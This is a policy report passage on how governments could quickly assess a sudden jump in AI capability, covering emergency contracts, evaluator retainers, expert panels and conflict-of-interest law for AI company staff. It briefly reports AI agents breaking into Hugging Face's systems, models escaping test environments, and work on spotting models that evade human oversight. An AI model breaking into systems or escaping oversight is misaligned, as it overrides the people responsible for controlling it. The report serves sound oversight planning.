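The quickest legal route is an urgent purchase. If a contracting officer finds "unusual and compelling urgency", the agency can skip full competition, the public notice and the normal registration of suppliers. A protest from a rival supplier doesn't stop the work, and nobody has to declare an emergency. CAISI could try this on the Friday after Tern's maker called. But the supplier might have no cleared staff, and CAISI and the supplier would have to settle every term that weekend. LawAI is also unsure how much the remaining purchasing rules would delay the purchase.

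An agency can sometimes redirect an existing contract, because many government contracts, especially those with intelligence agencies, let officials change the focus of the work. The contractor's staff already have clearances and computer accounts, so this could be very fast if the contract covers the right people, but often it won't. Alliant 2, for example, is a large federal contract that includes AI, but it mainly helps agencies modernise their everyday computer systems. LawAI recommends checking existing contracts now and writing a crisis clause into new ones.

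Agencies usually prepare by signing a standing contract with several suppliers, known as an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, and placing orders under it as needed. The contract generally takes several months or more to set up, and each order then takes weeks, or up to two months. This is still too slow for a first answer on Tern. CAISI could avoid the wait by signing an order at the start of each year for a fixed number of emergency days, which it could then activate with a phone call.

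"Other transaction" agreements are exempt from most purchasing rules, and the government used them heavily to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Congress has authorized the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, among others, to use them, but not the Commerce Department, so NIST and CAISI cannot. The agreements might not help CAISI much anyway, because they are meant for research and prototypes rather than for buying services, and they can take longer to negotiate than ordinary contracts.

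### What contractors may not decide

Under federal rules, only government employees may do work that involves using discretion on the government's behalf. LawAI thinks contractors would usually be allowed to test a model and advise on the results. An evaluator on retainer could report that two of Tern's three attacks work, but an official would have to decide whether to ask the company to delay its release.

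A contractor's advice on a jump in AI capability comes close to a government decision, so the agency must have enough skilled employees to judge the contractor's work and suggest alternatives. It must also decide in advance who will review it. Contractors may not direct federal employees, so a manager from METR could not run a joint team that included CAISI staff.

These rules limit how much outside help CAISI could use. If each outside team needed two experienced CAISI employees to check its work, five teams would occupy ten of the 15 to 25 people who could probably work on a jump. A retainer can add to a core team, but an agency without its own evaluators could not legally or sensibly rely on one.

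### Contracts that already exist

The closest American equivalent to a retainer covers evaluations of AI's chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025) announces agreements with Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. They have a ceiling of $3 million and run for one year, with options for four more. NIST had asked for suppliers who could work "on an as needed basis", but under this kind of agreement neither side is committed until NIST places an order.

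By December 2025, Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* listed one order to SecureBio, for $331,800. Signature Science (2025) offers laboratory studies of how much a model helps a novice. To test hacking ability, NIST used an existing cybersecurity contract. HigherGov (2025) records an order worth up to $2.1 million to the company Analygence to develop test tasks over a year.

UK AISI has bought many kinds of outside help. In January 2024 it hired Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, to evaluate hacking abilities. It awarded the contract without competition, and the value grew from £195,434 to £293,151, according to DSIT (2024). That October it hired Smarter Society to run a fund that would "massively increase" the number of outside evaluations it could use. DSIT (2025) puts that contract at £2.3 million. In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK beat 17 other bidders to a £5 million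 contract as the institute's partner for research on hacking and autonomy, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025).

Two other British contracts would be useful in an emergency. DSIT's *AISI Analysis Call-off Contract (Full Service)* lets the institute commission research "at pace" from a supplier that already knows its work. The other, described by DSIT (2025), supplies volunteers and a platform for about 20 studies of how much AI helps people with a task. Having that supplier ready could allow the full assessment of Tern to happen sooner.

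The dates on these contracts give a rough idea of how long officials take to sign them. The first listed order to SecureBio came 64 days after its agreement. The Rethink Priorities contract for hacking tests took even longer, although it used a system set up in advance for buying AI services (DSIT, 2025).

| Contract | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Smarter Society, evaluation fund | End of bidding to award | 12 |
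| UK: Pattern Labs, hacking evaluation | Award to start | 17 |
| US: chemical and biological agreements | End of bidding to award | 58 |
| US: first listed order to SecureBio | Agreement to order | 64 |
| UK: Rethink Priorities, hacking tests | End of bidding to start | 103 |

The intervals cover different steps, and none of these purchases was an emergency. NIST may have had nothing to order from SecureBio before October. But Smarter Society's contract and the contract that took 103 days both went through the same British purchasing system, so having a system in place does not guarantee speed.

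The European Union's AI Office is buying expertise for longer periods. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice seeks contractors to help the office assess the risks of general-purpose models. The tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, five of them for particular risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The group includes SecureBio and the French organisation SaferAI, with three subcontractors.

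Over three years this group will model risks, build and run tests, and brief the Commission on new AI models. If all six lots last three years and are of similar size, each is worth about €500,000 a year. That would pay for only a handful of specialists, so the AI Office should not expect the full staff of six organisations to be available in an emergency.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU has a more ambitious arrangement for cyberattacks. *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a €36 million scheme in which private security companies commit in advance to help with major incidents. ENISA chooses the companies, each of which must pass a check on who owns and controls it. It also decides on requests for help, which can come from national cyber authorities, EU institutions and some associated countries. One contract provides up to €18 million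 over four years for three companies to cover nine countries, or at most an average of €500,000 per country per year.

The Commission handed the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to ENISA in August 2025, according to GIT Sicherheit's *ENISA to Manage €36 Million EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). ENISA's description of the reserve doesn't mention any use of it so far, so we don't know how quickly it would work in a real incident.

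Two parts of the design are still worth copying. One agency sorts out competing requests, and companies can spend unused days helping clients prepare for attacks. The ownership check would be harder to copy because Europe has many security companies but few AI evaluators. A strict rule could exclude SecureBio, which is in Massachusetts and already works for the AI Office.

### One team promised to several governments

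Several of these organisations already have more than one client, and retainers would make that overlap a serious problem. SecureBio (2026) calls its EU work its second major government contract for biological tests, after the one from CAISI. SaferAI also has two government clients, and DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a £63,543 contract for it to review UK AISI's methods of assessing risk. Signature Science offers its services to AI developers as well as CAISI, and Irregular has tested Astra. None of them has broken a promise by taking several clients, because their known contracts are mostly for planned work.

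Several clients can keep the same evaluator or laboratory on retainer if they rarely need it at the same time, but after a capability jump they would all call on the same weekend.

Suppose an evaluator has ten people who can test hacking abilities and has promised six each to the United States, Britain, the EU and an AI company, or 24 in all. If all four need help at once and the evaluator divides its staff equally, each gets an average of 2.5 people. That would shorten the hypothetical 24-day evaluation to about 20 days, whereas the promised six would shorten it to 17.

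Governments could reduce this risk by requiring each evaluator to disclose its other standing commitments, and by reserving named people whom the evaluator may not promise to anyone else. This would cost more, and an evaluator might refuse to reveal a company client. The drill would test the promise well, especially if two governments held theirs on the same day.

The overlap does less harm when governments are buying tests rather than evaluators' time. SecureBio will add its Virology Capabilities Test to the AI Office's collection, and CAISI could run the same test on the same day without taking anyone away from Europe. Governments should get as many tests as possible delivered before an emergency and save the evaluators' time for new tests.

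### Paying people to wait or to work

The cost of keeping six evaluators on retainer could vary widely with what they do between emergencies. At the Institute for Progress's rate of about $454,000 per person per year, each evaluator costs roughly $2,060 a day, assuming 220 working days a year. A contractor might charge more.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | What the government gets without an emergency |
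|---|---|---|
| Full-time standby | $2.7 million | Six people waiting |
| Full-time routine work that the government can interrupt | $2.7 million | 1,320 days of work |
| 20 prepaid days each | $250,000 | 120 days of work, if unused days convert as in the EU reserve |
| 10 training days each, with other days paid only when used | $125,000 | 60 days of training |

Paying evaluators only to wait makes little sense, because they would lose touch with the latest models. Giving them routine work costs the same, keeps them in practice, and lets the government know in advance whom it will get. But the $2.7 million cost is more than a quarter of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. Prepaid days are much cheaper and could cover more fields, though the evaluators would spend most of the year on other clients' projects and might be harder to pull away from them.

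CAISI could combine the two, with interruptible contracts for hacking and biology and prepaid days for less common specialities. The routine work has to be something that can wait, such as building new tests, rather than an audit with a legal deadline. The first set of tests from CAISI and Scale AI took 20 months, so a three-week pause to assess Tern would hardly have mattered.

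## What can an on-call panel of academics contribute?

A panel of academics can tell a government how far to trust a test result. Evaluators on retainer test the model using their own software. Panel members usually meet for a few hours to read what the evaluators found, look for faults in the method and try to agree on how sure anyone can be of the result. This gives officials a second opinion from people who work for neither the government nor the developer, and the public may find the conclusion easier to believe.

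On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which reviews the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones, and it declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. Because the review came about two months after the incident ended, it could help governments write better rules but not handle the emergency.

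It also drew criticism. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a company's careless security as a mysterious fault in a model. This is only partly fair, because *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Either complaint can undermine the credibility that such a panel is meant to provide.

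### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be citizens of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The Commission invited applications on 16 June 2025 and appointed all 60 members almost a year later, on 1 June 2026.

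According to the European Commission, most of the panel's members are academics, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, are also members, so the panel has more practical experience of testing than most academic committees. But it draws on the same few people as other bodies do, including Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. Apollo now has an agreement with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider whether Hobbhahn could work on a task about an OpenAI model.

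The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", such as very high capability. An alert needs a majority, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require the company to act, or close the alert. The office can ask for more evidence before the two weeks begin.

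Getting that evidence is harder. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a company, but only if a third of the panel backs the request. The AI Office then has another two weeks to consider the request and may refuse it. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and two other members may see them. At least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert would therefore have to rely on their colleagues' account of the documents. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

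By late November 2026 the panel had done useful but modest work. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, such as whether the incidents had affected the EU. When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work. The Commission has not announced any qualified alerts.

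An alert about an unreleased model might also raise legal problems. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and a company could raise similar doubts about Tern.

The Commission can appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf, but a member who does so might then have to give up a related panel task. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has separately hired METR and other specialists to help regulators spot signs that models could evade human oversight.

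### Britain's emergency science group

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. When COBR, the government's crisis committee, activates it, the chief scientific adviser invites scientists with relevant expertise from government, universities and industry. The adviser can also call a "precautionary" meeting before COBR asks for one. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counts at least ten activations between the swine flu outbreak of 2009 and Covid-19.

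SAGE's sub-groups do much of the detailed work. During the pandemic, several university teams separately estimated how fast the virus was spreading. A modelling sub-group compared their estimates and agreed on a range, which SAGE used along with other groups' papers to advise ministers. The same method would suit AI. UK AISI and an outside evaluator could each test Tern, and a panel could work out why their results differed.

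SAGE first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, three weeks after China reported the first cases to the WHO, but it met within days of the Fukushima accident. On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami, its chair, John Beddington, told the British embassy in Tokyo that even a reasonable worst case would not seriously endanger people in the city. Nobody yet knew how much radiation had escaped, but physics and distance limited the harm it could do in Tokyo. An AI panel could rarely offer such reassurance, because tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do, and no known law sets an upper limit.

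Reviews of SAGE's pandemic work found that the government made its advice hard to challenge by withholding most members' names until May 2020 and publishing its papers slowly. That month, other scientists set up a rival group, Independent SAGE. In 2021 two parliamentary committees criticised British advisers for groupthink and for not learning enough from other countries. In 2025 the UK's public inquiry praised the speed and quality of SAGE's advice, but found that ministers had not given it clear objectives. Asking SAGE whether Tern is "safe" would repeat that mistake, and it would be better to ask whether the evidence justifies a three-week delay.

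SAGE has no publicly known role in AI emergencies, although COBR could activate it for one. UK AISI reported directly on Mythos Preview in 2026. In July of that year, Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE during the pandemic, became chair of an AI taskforce that borrows practices from Britain's Covid-19 taskforce, according to *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026). SAGE also does not meet for every emergency. *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid* (Research Professional News) notes that SAGE did not meet during a summer with a monkeypox outbreak and fears about Ukraine's nuclear plants.

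### The American law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when a US agency sets up or manages a group that includes outsiders, such as a panel of professors, and wants advice from the group as a whole. The agency must then file a charter, balance the membership and have a federal official oversee every meeting. It must normally announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead and let the public attend.

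If CAISI announced a meeting on the Friday after Tern's maker called, the panel could normally meet on day 16 at the earliest, and the charter would probably take longer. Agencies can shorten the notice period in exceptional circumstances and close meetings to the public if they would reveal secrets, but they still need the charter.

Congress and the courts have left several ways around these duties.

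| Route | What officials get | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask experts one at a time | Separate opinions, possibly the same day | No agreed view |
| Use a working group under an existing committee | Private technical discussion | The full committee must consider the findings before officials receive them |
| Ask the National Academies | A joint view from independent scientists | Slow unless the members are already in place |
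| Commission JASON | A joint view from scientists with clearances | Members do most of their work in summer |

The law also exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Professors on intermittent faculty appointments probably don't count as either, so CAISI should check with its lawyers before asking a group of them for joint advice. Running tests is not giving advice, so the law would not stop these professors from working as evaluators.

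The National Academies are private bodies that advise the government under their own, lighter rules. In 2020 they set up a standing committee on infectious disease, which answered some of the White House's questions about Covid-19 within days.

JASON is a group of a few dozen academics, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government on defence science since 1960. They choose their own members, and many hold high-level clearances. For many years the research centre MITRE managed the group under contract, so an agency could order a study without chartering a committee. JASON's way of working would suit work on Tern better than its traditional membership would, because few members are likely to have tested a frontier model.

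Standing bodies depend on their sponsors' continued support. The Pentagon ended its contract for JASON in 2019, and the Energy Department had to take over as sponsor. In January 2025, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had reviewed the Log4j flaw and was investigating a Chinese attack on American phone companies.

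### Independence, time and access

Academics have less to gain from finding a model safe than a developer's staff do, and they have less reason than civil servants to fear ministers. A university can also supply experts in fields as different as statistics, virology and power engineering, each of whom a panel needs for only a few hours.

Academics are often not fully independent of AI companies, which fund university research and give academics free computing power or early access to models. The EU's rule on contracts would exclude a professor who consults for Tern's maker but might not exclude one whose doctoral students the company pays. Banning everyone with any such link would leave few people who know the latest models. It is more practical to publish all the links and keep anyone with a tie to a developer from assessing its models, as long as the panel is large enough to replace them.

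Members also have classes to teach. The UK government (2021) gave the universities most affected by SAGE's pandemic work a lump sum to cover teaching and other duties, and offered members personal security support. Teaching would be less of a problem for a weekend's work on Tern than for a month's, when a professor might have to miss several weeks of lectures.

Answering the panel's questions would also take up the evaluators' time. If all ten members of a core team spent two hours a day on this, they would lose a quarter of an eight-hour day. One evaluator should speak for the team while a small secretariat writes the papers, as civil servants do for SAGE.

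Access is the hardest problem to fix. Members who cannot use the model must rely on records from the evaluators and the developer, and an error in those records could mislead the whole panel. For Tern, one or two members with clearances could watch some of the runs and choose others for the evaluators to repeat.

### What a panel could say about Tern

The following example assumes a standing panel whose members already have clearances.

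| Day | Evidence available | What the panel could say |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Saturday) | The company's account and the government's test plan | Which claims the tests can settle, and which comparisons are missing |
| 7 (Thursday) | Repeated attacks and a few runs on better-defended networks | How strong the early findings are, and what they leave open |
| 30 (Saturday) | Tests of safeguards, rival models and several computing budgets | A written judgement, with degrees of confidence and any dissent |

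On day 2 the panel could keep the evaluators from wasting the weekend, even though it could not say whether Tern was dangerous. It might ask them to run the same prompts on weaker models, the check that would have helped officials most in the dispute over Fable. It might also ask for a record of every hint the company's two engineers gave. The panel would then give ministers a short note on what they could safely say in public on Monday.

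By day 7, suppose that two of the three attacks have worked without the engineers, and that Tern has failed all ten runs against a better-defended network. An official might take those ten failures as good news. A statistician on the panel would point out that a model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail ten times in a row fairly often:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts with the same model would succeed at least once with a probability of

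1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

The panel could therefore advise ministers not to describe well-defended networks as safe, and ask for more runs.

If the EU's panel had enough evidence to send a complete qualified alert that day, the AI Office would have until day 21 to respond, which is the day the company planned to release Tern. A week's delay in the vote would push the deadline past the release.

By day 30 the company will have released Tern or postponed it, and the panel could help ministers decide whether to keep any restrictions. Its members might agree that Tern can attack poorly defended substations but disagree about whether a novice could get it to do so. If the panel published that disagreement, without details of the attacks, hospitals and grid operators would learn more than they would from a vague consensus, and evaluators would know what to test next.

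## Should staff of AI companies help a government assess AI models?

Engineers at AI companies have the hands-on knowledge of new models that academic panels mostly lack, but they have the most to gain or lose from the result of an assessment. American law already stops most of them from testing their own employer's model as temporary federal employees, but it allows them to explain the model to government evaluators or run it while the evaluators watch.

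### What company staff can offer

The two engineers who first tested Tern could save evaluators days of work. They know which prompts and tools they used, how many attempts failed before the first success, and how much they helped the model. They could also restart a crashed run, supply a version without safeguards, or say whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Few people outside the company could do any of this with an unreleased model.

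Engineers at rival companies know less about Tern, but they run frontier models every day and know a lot about elicitation. They are likely to know which settings affect a model's performance as much as the token limit did in UK AISI's tests. They may also know whether their own company's models can do what Tern did, though their employer might not let them say.

### How their judgement can bend

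The most obvious problem is that staff of AI companies often have a financial stake in the result. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000 a year, and AI companies often pay partly in shares. If a bad finding cut the share price by 10%, an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000, more than the top salary on the main federal pay scale in 2025 ($195,200).

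An engineer on loan for three weeks also has to go back to the managers whose product they may have delayed. Even without shares or a job at stake, someone who spent a year building Tern's safeguards will probably find it hard to believe that those safeguards are weak. A rival's engineer has an incentive to find fault with Tern, because a delay would help their employer, and they might also learn how Tern works while testing it.

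Company staff may have reasons to exaggerate danger, so officials cannot correct for bias by assuming that they always play it down. A company may want investors to think its model is extremely powerful, and some engineers think the whole industry should slow down.

### What American law forbids

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take a substantial personal part in a specific official matter that would directly affect their own finances. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful. The statute, *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), expressly covers special government employees. Under the federal regulations in *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (1996), investigating, giving advice or taking a single critical step can count as taking part. Testing Tern before officials decide what to do about its release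 would almost certainly count.

Employees must also treat some other people's interests as their own, including those of a spouse, a minor child and any outside employer. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains that an outside employer counts even if it is a nonprofit or the job is unpaid.

Suppose CAISI wants to borrow Maya, a researcher at the publicly traded company that makes Tern. She owns 100 of the company's shares, worth $9,000. She also has 500 "unvested" restricted stock units, which are promises of shares she will receive only if she stays at the company long enough.

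| What Maya does | Can she test Tern for CAISI without a waiver? |
|---|---|
| Keeps her job and her shares | No, because her employer's interests count as her own |
| Keeps her job and sells her shares | No, for the same reason |
| Resigns and gives up the units | Yes, if an ethics official agrees |
| Resigns after the company lets the units vest early | Probably not for two years |

In the third case, Maya can keep her 100 shares because the regulation exempts holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies. The limit applies to the combined holdings of Maya, her spouse and her minor children in the affected companies. She needs the ethics official's agreement because people might reasonably doubt her impartiality towards a company she left less than a year ago.

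The exemption does not cover stock units or options, however few, because they are not yet shares. According to the Office of Government Ethics, they can create a conflict from the day the employee receives them. Early vesting would give Maya shares she could sell, but if it counts as a special payment of more than $10,000, it can bar her from matters involving the company for two years. She might avoid the bar if the company already offered early vesting to people who left for other jobs.

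A researcher from a rival company would probably have a similar problem. In one of the regulation's examples, a government adviser reviewing a new cancer drug owns $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only competing drug. The adviser may take part only because a separate exemption covers up to $25,000 of listed shares in companies that the decision affects indirectly. That exemption doesn't cover jobs, so if holding back Tern would clearly help a rival, the rival's employees would need a waiver to test it for the government.

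Section 208 allows two main kinds of waiver. An agency can decide in writing, before the work begins, that an employee's interest is too small to affect their integrity. For members of formal advisory committees, it can instead decide that the need for their help outweighs the conflict. The second kind would suit an emergency much better, but it would not cover someone testing Tern, who would not be serving on such a committee. Congress could extend it to evaluators and require agencies to publish each waiver.

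### What special government employee status changes

An agency can give special government employee status to someone it has already hired. Before the person starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that they will serve no more than 130 days in the next 365. According to LawAI, if the work unexpectedly runs longer, they keep the status for the rest of the 365 days. The status relaxes some ethics rules but not the ones that matter most for testing Tern.

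| Rule | Regular employee | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Work on matters affecting one's own or one's employer's finances (section 208) | Forbidden without a waiver or exemption | Same |
| Outside pay for government work (section 209) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| After leaving, representing others to the government in a specific case one worked on (section 207) | Forbidden permanently | Same |
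| While serving, representing others to the government (sections 203 and 205) | Forbidden in most matters | Forbidden in cases one worked on and, after 60 days' service in a year, in cases before one's own agency |
| Delaying tax on shares that the agency orders one to sell | Possible | Not possible |

The change to section 209 makes short service affordable, because an AI company can keep paying its researcher's full salary. But that salary may also keep the researcher loyal to the company.

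Under Section 207, a researcher who helped to assess Tern and then joined its maker could never represent the company to CAISI about that assessment. They could still work on the company's other models and, if they revealed nothing confidential, advise colleagues behind the scenes.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. The exemptions for small holdings cover only publicly traded shares, so nobody could use them for Anthropic shares before then. A former employee with a few shares may now be able to test a model for the government without selling them.

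The $15,000 limit is low for shares whose price moves as much as Anthropic's. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on Friday 20 November. A former employee with 150 shares would have had $16,725 at the opening price, above the limit, and $13,245 at Friday's close, below it. The regulation suggests a standing order with a broker to sell whatever exceeds the limit.

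Staff may not be able to sell their shares straight away. Up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, directors (other than founders) and consultants became eligible for sale on the first day. Four more batches, belonging to insiders generally, bring the total to about 1.6 billion by 2 February, and the rest follow in stages over about a year. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that the company had considered requiring ordinary staff to sell only through preset trading plans. US securities rules generally require ordinary staff to wait at least 30 days between adopting such a plan and making their first sale.

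Insider-trading law is another reason to sell early. An expert who learns on Thursday night that Tern can attack power networks may have information that would move share prices, and cannot lawfully trade on it. A government should therefore ask reservists to sell their holdings when they join, rather than after they are called up. The listing makes this easier for former employees, but people who still work for Anthropic remain tied to its interests even if they own no shares.

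### British and European rules

Britain relies mainly on the Civil Service Management Code rather than on a criminal law like section 208. Civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings and follow their department's instructions about them. They must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. Because this rule covers decisions, a department can more easily let a secondee from an AI company run tests while someone else decides how to respond. The rule also leaves more to the judgement of the secondee's manager.

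The European Union is stricter about formal evaluations. Under the AI Act, experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must have no ties to any AI provider, so a rival's engineer could not test Tern on the Commission's behalf. The developer's own staff may still have to explain their model, because the Commission can require the developer to supply information and access.

### Earlier experts with two employers

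During the Second World War, hundreds of American executives helped run war production for a dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. The token dollar got around the ban on unpaid government service. In 1942, a Senate committee under Harry Truman complained that these men's companies were winning a large share of defence contracts. The committee thought that most of the men were honest but that they saw problems the way their industries did. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, replied that he could not get people with the same knowledge on government pay, and the committee let him keep the executives.

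Nelson's rules kept the executives out of decisions about their own firms, but could not remove a bias that their whole industry shared. An engineer from any AI company might likewise underrate the case for delaying a release, because all of these companies want to release models quickly.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows that asking members with a conflict of interest to stand aside can work. Its members included company executives as well as officials. When the board investigated a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service in 2023, its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, took her place. The board's report harshly criticized Microsoft. But the board had months to investigate and enough members to replace her, whereas a small emergency team might have only one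 expert on industrial controls.

In June 2025, the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels. They included Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who kept their company jobs and advised the Army part-time. The Army promised to keep them away from work involving their companies. Such work is hard to define when the advice is about military technology in general, since almost any recommendation could help or hurt a large supplier, but it would be easier to define for an assessment of a single model.

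UK AISI has mostly relied on people who have left AI companies. Jade Leung used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former staff no longer answer to an AI company, but their knowledge of the newest models soon goes out of date. A past employer can also be a political problem, as it was for Collin Burns at CAISI.

### Independent evaluators have ties too

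Even if a government excluded company staff, some of the remaining experts would have ties to AI companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for this work, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Donors can have ties as well. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is a major funder of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic.

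These ties are usually weaker than a salary or shares, but a company could punish an unwelcome finding by ending an evaluator's early access to its models. An organisation that depends on that access might therefore soften its wording without being asked.

American law deals with some of these cases. Another example in the regulation concerns a university researcher who advises the government on a heart device. The device's maker also pays the university to help develop a kidney device. The researcher may advise on the heart device because the advice will not affect the university's contract. Advising on the kidney device would be a conflict of interest, because the advice could change how much work the contract requires. Similarly, a professor whose laboratory receives free credits from Tern's maker could probably test Tern if the result would not affect the credits. An ethics official would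 need to read the credit agreement to be sure.

### How freely can company staff speak?

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), a week before the company publicly explained them.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the three researchers had done.

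The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

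The public evidence does not show which account is right. If OpenAI is right, three experienced researchers misjudged what they were allowed to share. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose their job over contact with an evaluator the company invited in. Either way, an engineer answering CAISI's questions about Tern would have good reason to say as little as possible.

Governments could reduce this fear by getting each company to agree in writing, in advance, which subjects its engineers may discuss. The company would also name a manager who can settle doubtful cases within an hour, and promise not to punish honest answers on permitted subjects. California law already protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it might not cover an engineer who only explained how to get better results from Tern.

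### Admit them, exclude them or limit their role?

Supporters of using company staff argue that a government will get a worse assessment if it turns away the people with the most current knowledge. The America First Policy Institute says that many experts hesitate to join the government because they would have to give up their private income and most of their shares. It proposes $100 million for a part-time military technology reserve whose members would keep their private jobs. LawAI also sees conflict-of-interest rules as a major barrier, though it considers them vital for preventing people from using public service for private gain. Supporters think it is enough for company staff to declare their interests and work under close supervision.

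One argument for excluding company staff is that supervision cannot catch every bias. An evaluator who stops a run early or chooses a slightly worse prompt may make a dangerous model look safe, and nobody else may notice. Company employees might also take a rival's secrets back to their own company. Even if everyone behaved perfectly, hospitals and power companies might not trust an assessment that the developer's own staff had helped to write.

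A compromise is to let company staff explain and operate a model while others judge it. The staff can do this as company employees, so they need no special appointment. But operating a model also involves judgement, because whoever sets the token limit or decides that a failed run was a technical fault can change the result.

Company staff can help to find a model's abilities, but people without ties to the industry should decide what a failed attempt means. If a company engineer gets Tern to break into a test network, independent evaluators can repeat the attack and check it. If the engineer tries and fails, the cause might be Tern's limits, a poor method or a lack of effort.

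Suppose an independent team has a 60% chance of finding Tern's most dangerous ability within a week, and a less motivated company engineer has a 30% chance. If they work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72%.

Even a company engineer who helps half-heartedly adds something to a government team's assessment. The gain would be smaller if the engineer and the team tried the same methods, and it could disappear if the engineer persuaded the team not to try a promising one. Evaluators should therefore never drop a test only because company staff say it is pointless.

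### Four safeguards, tested on Tern

A rival's engineer could send prompts to Tern from a government computer without seeing its weights or any details of its training. American law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets improperly. But Tern's answers might reveal useful methods, which the engineer would remember after returning to the rival company. For tests that need deeper access, supervised engineers from the company that made Tern would be safer.

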